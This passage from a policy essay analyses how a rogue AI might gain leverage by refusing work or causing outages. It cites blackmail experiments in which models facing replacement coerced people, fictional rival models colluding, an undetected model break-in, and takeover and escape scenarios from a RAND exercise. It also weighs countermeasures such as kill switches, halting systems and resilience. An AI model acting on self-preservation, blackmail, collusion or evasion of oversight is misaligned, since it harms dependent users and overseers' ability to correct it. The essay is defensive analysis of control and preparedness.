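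Real models are less uniform than this. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model behaved harmfully in most runs but not all, so identical copies can act differently in the same situation. If 80% of a model's copies refused to work, people could still use the other 20%. But they might not dare to, since a copy that kept working might be waiting for a better moment.

Models from different companies should be less likely to fail together. Suppose a firm can use any of three models, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down at once only one millionth of the time. If a shared problem takes down all three even 0.1% of the time, their simultaneous downtime is about a thousand times as high. The September outage is a reason not to assume that failures are independent.

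Rival models might also refuse for the same reason without coordinating. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, models from several companies chose the same tactic when they faced replacement. In the AI Futures Project's sequel, an American and a Chinese model secretly join forces because each is misaligned and expects to gain from it. No public evidence shows rival models doing this in real use, and models with different goals would have reasons to betray each other. For example, a model that kept working during a rival's strike could take over all the rival's customers.

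### The case that this leverage is low

Competing models are the best reason to think that an AI would gain little power today by withholding its work. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and others give theirs away for anyone to run on their own machines. A customer who loses access to one model can usually switch to another that is almost as good. Similarly, in the sequel to *AI 2027*, the countries that can shut Agent-4 down are the ones that have another model.

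Most organisations also still employ people who did the work before AI arrived. They would be slower than the AI, and they might resent being asked to do jobs they had been told were obsolete. But an insurer with experienced claims staff, for example, could put them on urgent cases the same day.

Judged by the five tests, reliance on AI currently looks like a weak source of leverage over a society. For most uses, people could probably switch to another model before serious harm occurred, and the fallbacks are fairly good. The model's developer controls the servers and can load an older version, so an AI that refused to work would be unlikely to keep the harm going or survive for long. Its one strength as a bargainer is that it could end the harm by going back to work.

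These advantages could disappear without anyone noticing, because an unused fallback looks like a waste of money. A firm that has paid for a second model and a team of human experts for three years without needing either will be tempted to drop both. If it changed its mind, it could probably sign up with another AI company within days, but rebuilding the team might take a year, and much longer if every other firm in the industry were trying to hire the same people.

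## What would weaken such a threat?

People could refuse a rogue AI's demands with less harm to themselves if they had spare models and experienced staff. Governments would also need to find out quickly who was attacking them, and to stop the attack without doing as much damage as the attack would. In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which officials and analysts had trouble with both.

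### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, in two-hour sessions with different players each time. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They all played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

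The players first learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread around the world and started taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

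In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess could prevent it from responding appropriately.

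A rogue AI might gain time if governments blamed each other. Even accidents can cause suspicion, as the outages of November 2026 did. Faster attribution would help governments choose a response and ignore criminals who falsely claimed to be a rogue AI. But if an AI really had caused an outage, faster attribution would also confirm its claim and make its next threat more believable.

The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

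The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. While they were unsure, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures that would themselves cause disruption. They asked which machines they could switch off without switching off all of them, which infrastructure to disconnect first, and what this would do to the economy. In two runs, they also discussed how the public would react. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

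Players in every run wanted to shut down selected machines, but thought the government had little ability to do so. Private companies own most of this equipment, and some of its makers are abroad. The players also lacked backup systems for finance, food and health care, experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and an established channel to China for this kind of emergency. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need to coordinate a response.

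Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their pessimism partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had spread worldwide before anyone identified them. The gaps in planning are more informative, because most would also matter in an attack by a state or criminal gang.

The AI in the exercise never communicated, so players never had to decide whether to concede or whether to trust its promises. The exercise therefore tested how people respond to a crisis but not how they bargain. RAND plans further runs in which players may have faster attribution or better-protected infrastructure. RAND could also have the AI make a demand, and tell some groups that hospitals have two days of fuel and others that hospitals have ten. If the groups told ten days refused more often, that would be some evidence that buffers reduce an attacker's leverage.

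### Three last resorts

The players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), who also worked on the exercise, assessed those weapons, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI programs. Vermeer chose options that might reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to use alone at short notice.

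People could try to disable the AI's hardware with electromagnetic pulses, by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would disable, because buildings shield the electronics inside them and data centres may be especially well shielded. In Vermeer's rough example, exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI, leaving them worse off if the AI recovered first.

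**Global internet shutdown.** The internet has no central switch and has many alternative routes, so shutting it down would need cooperation from organisations in many countries. For its shutdown, Iran's government only had to control the networks in one country. A worldwide shutdown would disrupt finance, traffic control and emergency services, and Vermeer doubts that it would completely cut off a capable AI. Even if it stopped the AI from spreading, people would still have to find and remove the existing copies without using the internet to organise the work.

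**Specialised AI.** One type of program would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. These programs could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could take over. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the others, but nobody has shown that it would work. Strict limits might make the programs too weak to win, but loosening them might leave people with a second AI they could not control.

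Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore very important. But the assessment covers only the most extreme cases, in which an AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and might be able to survive without human maintenance. Such an AI would have little need to hold anyone hostage, while one that still depended on people might be easier to stop with local measures.

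### Why a costly remedy helps the attacker

A government that can stop an attack has an alternative to conceding or enduring the harm, but this helps only if stopping the attack would be less burdensome than either.

Let K be the damage that the remedy itself does, and s the chance that it works. If it fails, the victim faces the same expected harm as before, which is p × H in the decision rule. The expected cost of trying it is then

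K + (1 − s) × p × H.

In the example from the first section, the full harm from an outage was $2 billion, and the chance of that harm was 80% if the country refused and 10% if it conceded. Without a remedy, the country would do better to accept any demand that cost it less than $1.4 billion.

Now suppose the country has a remedy that is certain to work but would do $5 billion of damage. The country would never use it, so the AI could still demand up to $1.4 billion. A remedy that did $100 million of damage and worked three times out of four would be much more useful. The expected cost of trying it would be $100 million plus a quarter of $1.6 billion, or $500 million. Conceding would still leave $200 million of expected harm, so the country would give up at most $300 million.

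A very destructive remedy can even help the AI. If ministers believe that they can resist only by shutting down the internet, a demand for a few thousand servers may seem moderate. The AI also has little reason to fear such a remedy, because it knows how much people would hurt themselves by using it. States often doubt nuclear threats for much the same reason. And if the AI frightened a government into a shutdown, it could cause far more harm than it could directly.

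People also need less certainty to justify using a cheaper remedy. Suppose a remedy would reliably prevent $2 billion of harm. If it costs $20 million, it is worth using when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%. If it costs $1 billion, the chance must exceed 50%. In RAND's scenario, investigators took a week to confirm that AI agents were responsible, so a remedy that people could justify only after confirmation would have been delayed by a week.

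### Narrower ways to stop an AI

Vermeer suggests that authorities who could identify specific targets might cut power to a group of data centres or to a region instead of using an electromagnetic pulse. Local measures like these would do less damage, but each requires people to know something about where the AI is or what it can reach.

| Measure | What it assumes | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
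| Isolate a system from the network | Its operators know what it is connected to and can run it alone | People who use that service |
| Cut power to a data centre | Authorities know that the AI is running there | The data centre's other customers |
| Halt the model at its developer | The AI is still on the developer's machines, and somebody has decided to stop it | People who rely on the model |

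Operators can often isolate a system quickly, but reconnecting it may take longer. Colonial Pipeline's staff closed the pipeline within minutes but needed days to restart it. A plan for disconnecting a water company's systems should therefore cover how to run the pumps in the meantime, who decides when it is safe to reconnect, and what evidence they need.

Developers can stop a model more precisely if it is still running on their own computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the system tracks all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that the company is extending it to other research. Each job needs permission to get more output from a model, and the system refuses the next request from any job marked as stopped.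 OpenAI wants to remove the delay, which comes from temporarily stored permissions. If the system fails, jobs get no more output until it is working again.

The 35 seconds are short compared with the hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to get through its hardest test network. But they are counted only from when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. Anthropic identified a break-in by one of its models about seven months after it happened. For an incident like that, earlier detection would help far more than a faster halt.

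Other safeguards aim to keep an AI from leaving the developer's machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then testing and monitoring them more closely before and after release. OpenAI's training runs have no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

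It is less clear when a developer or government should order a halt. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for treating an incident as an emergency. They recommend that developers write procedures for escalating a problem and practise them regularly. They warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

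American law may soon settle part of this question. In July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so when a model caused catastrophic harm. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and defying an emergency shutdown order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. In late November, Lieu was still trying to get it passed before the new Congress began, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

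For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty would be about 15 times its daily income from the model. A company earning $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day, so it could defy an order and still keep more than half of its income. The financial penalty would therefore be weakest against companies whose models people relied on most, though those companies would have other reasons to obey the government.

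Being able to slow a model down could be as useful as being able to shut it down completely. If hospitals and banks relied on a suspect model, officials might hesitate to switch it off on weak evidence. They could more easily justify limiting it to essential customers for a few hours while investigators checked it.

### How resilience changes the decision

Some measures reduce leverage by making an outage less harmful, even if they do not stop the attacker. Larger buffers delay the harm, fallbacks reduce the loss on each day the usual system is down, and rehearsing recovery shortens the time needed to restore the system.

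Let L be the daily loss, R the restoration time and B the number of days that the buffers last. If R is greater than B, the most that the victim should be willing to concede is

(p − q) × L × (R − B).

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the outage cost $200 million a day for 10 days.

| Preparation | Days of harm | Daily loss | Most it is worth conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $200 million | $1.4 billion |
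| Buffers that last two days | 8 | $200 million | $1.12 billion |
| Recovery two days faster | 8 | $200 million | $1.12 billion |
| A fallback that avoids 40% of the loss | 10 | $120 million | $840 million |
| All three | 6 | $120 million | $504 million |

If the AI demanded something worth $1 billion, neither the two-day buffer nor the faster recovery alone would make refusal the better choice, but the two together would. In this example, an extra day of buffer and a day saved on repairs each reduce the largest concession by $140 million, so a country could choose whichever was cheaper. Combining the measures has a large effect because the fallback reduces the loss on each remaining day.

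Real services are more complicated because their supplies run out at different times, but past cases support the general idea. Spare refrigerators and staff on duty saved the French blood service's stocks. Colonial paid its ransom before it knew that its backups worked, which it might have learned earlier from a rehearsal.

Rehearsals are most useful when they include the difficult parts of recovery. Restoring one server on a quiet afternoon shows that a backup exists, but not that staff could rebuild thousands of machines after losing their email, their phones and the servers that record who may log in, which is closer to what Maersk faced.

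Having several suppliers helps when one fails or refuses to work. After NotPetya, only the customers with few alternative suppliers had measurably lower profits. This is the best-measured benefit of any of these preparations, although companies with many suppliers may also have been better prepared in other ways.

A second supplier also makes it cheaper to switch off an AI, provided the two suppliers' models don't fail together. Suppose that halting a model would cost its users $100 million a day. If another model could immediately do 80% of the work, the cost would fall to $20 million, and officials could order the halt on much weaker evidence.

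A superintelligence might overcome all of these preparations. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue against assuming that it would, since even such a system would have to obey the limits of computation and physics. Those limits are a good reason not to treat an AI as all-powerful, but it could still be far ahead of human defenders. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to their work, points out that defences strong enough to stop a rogue AI would also stop a person using an obedient one, which is a more practical reason to protect infrastructure.

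### Committing not to give in

A government can also raise C, the cost of conceding, by publicly promising to refuse. Breaking that promise would damage its reputation and could invite further threats. If breaking it would cost the best-prepared country in the table $300 million, the most that country should be willing to give up would fall from $504 million to $204 million.

Like a ban on ransom payments, a promise to refuse an attacker's demands is weak if attackers expect the government to make exceptions. Resilience makes the promise easier to believe, because ministers who can restore the water supply in two days may well keep their word. If restoring it would take two months, nobody is likely to believe them, and making the promise could leave the country with both an outage and a broken promise.

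A commitment would also need to cover people outside national government, because an AI that could not coerce a government might threaten a data-centre manager or a company's board instead. Companies would need to know in advance which concessions they may make on their own, and whom to tell when they receive a threat. Staff who expect to lose their jobs for reporting blackmail are more likely to keep quiet.

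People could also give AI systems less reason to make threats. A developer might promise to keep the weights of any model it switches off, so that shutdown need not be permanent. This might reassure a model whose only goal was to survive, but it would do less for one that aimed to keep pursuing another goal. In either case, the model would have to trust the developer.

Being able to withstand an attack may also make it less tempting to strike first, since a state that can survive an attack doesn't have to act on every alarming rumour. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose this for rivalry between states. They draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each side gained forces that could survive a surprise attack.

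The same reasoning could apply to a confrontation with an AI. If a country could manage for a month without its AI systems, its leaders would have time to find out what was happening before deciding whether to fight. But the Cold War comparison is only partial, because nuclear forces that survived an attack could retaliate, while full fuel tanks and paper forms only make an attack less rewarding. Such preparations would not deter an AI that wanted destruction for its own sake.

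### Is it worth the cost?

Spare capacity costs money every year, even if the attack it protects against never comes. Suppose the three measures in the table would cut the harm from an outage from $2 billion to $720 million. If a rogue AI had a 1% chance of causing such an outage each year, the measures would save an average of about $13 million a year, which would not pay for many fuel tanks and trained crews. If accidents and human attackers added a 4% chance of a similar outage, the average saving would rise to $64 million a year. On these invented figures, four-fifths of the benefit comes from protection against accidents and human attackers.

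Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could also be a competitive advantage. AI systems already leak information and delete software by mistake. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack. Over time, a country's advantage therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the damage from accidents. A country that adopts AI later but handles failures better could overtake an earlier adopter.

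But this could take a long time. Suppose one company gains $10 million a year from AI and loses $4 million to accidents, so it keeps $6 million. Its rival starts two years later and adopts AI more cautiously, gaining $8 million a year and losing $1 million, so it keeps $7 million. The cautious company's total earnings from AI would catch up only 14 years after the first company started. Few managers could wait that long, and a company under pressure from investors might cut its backup staff well before then.

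A bank that keeps its customers' records safe offline also protects the shops and employers that rely on it, but it may not be able to charge them for this. The same is true of a data centre that can disconnect one customer's AI without switching off a hospital's computers. Governments therefore have some reason to require or pay for resilience, especially where one company's failure would hurt many others.
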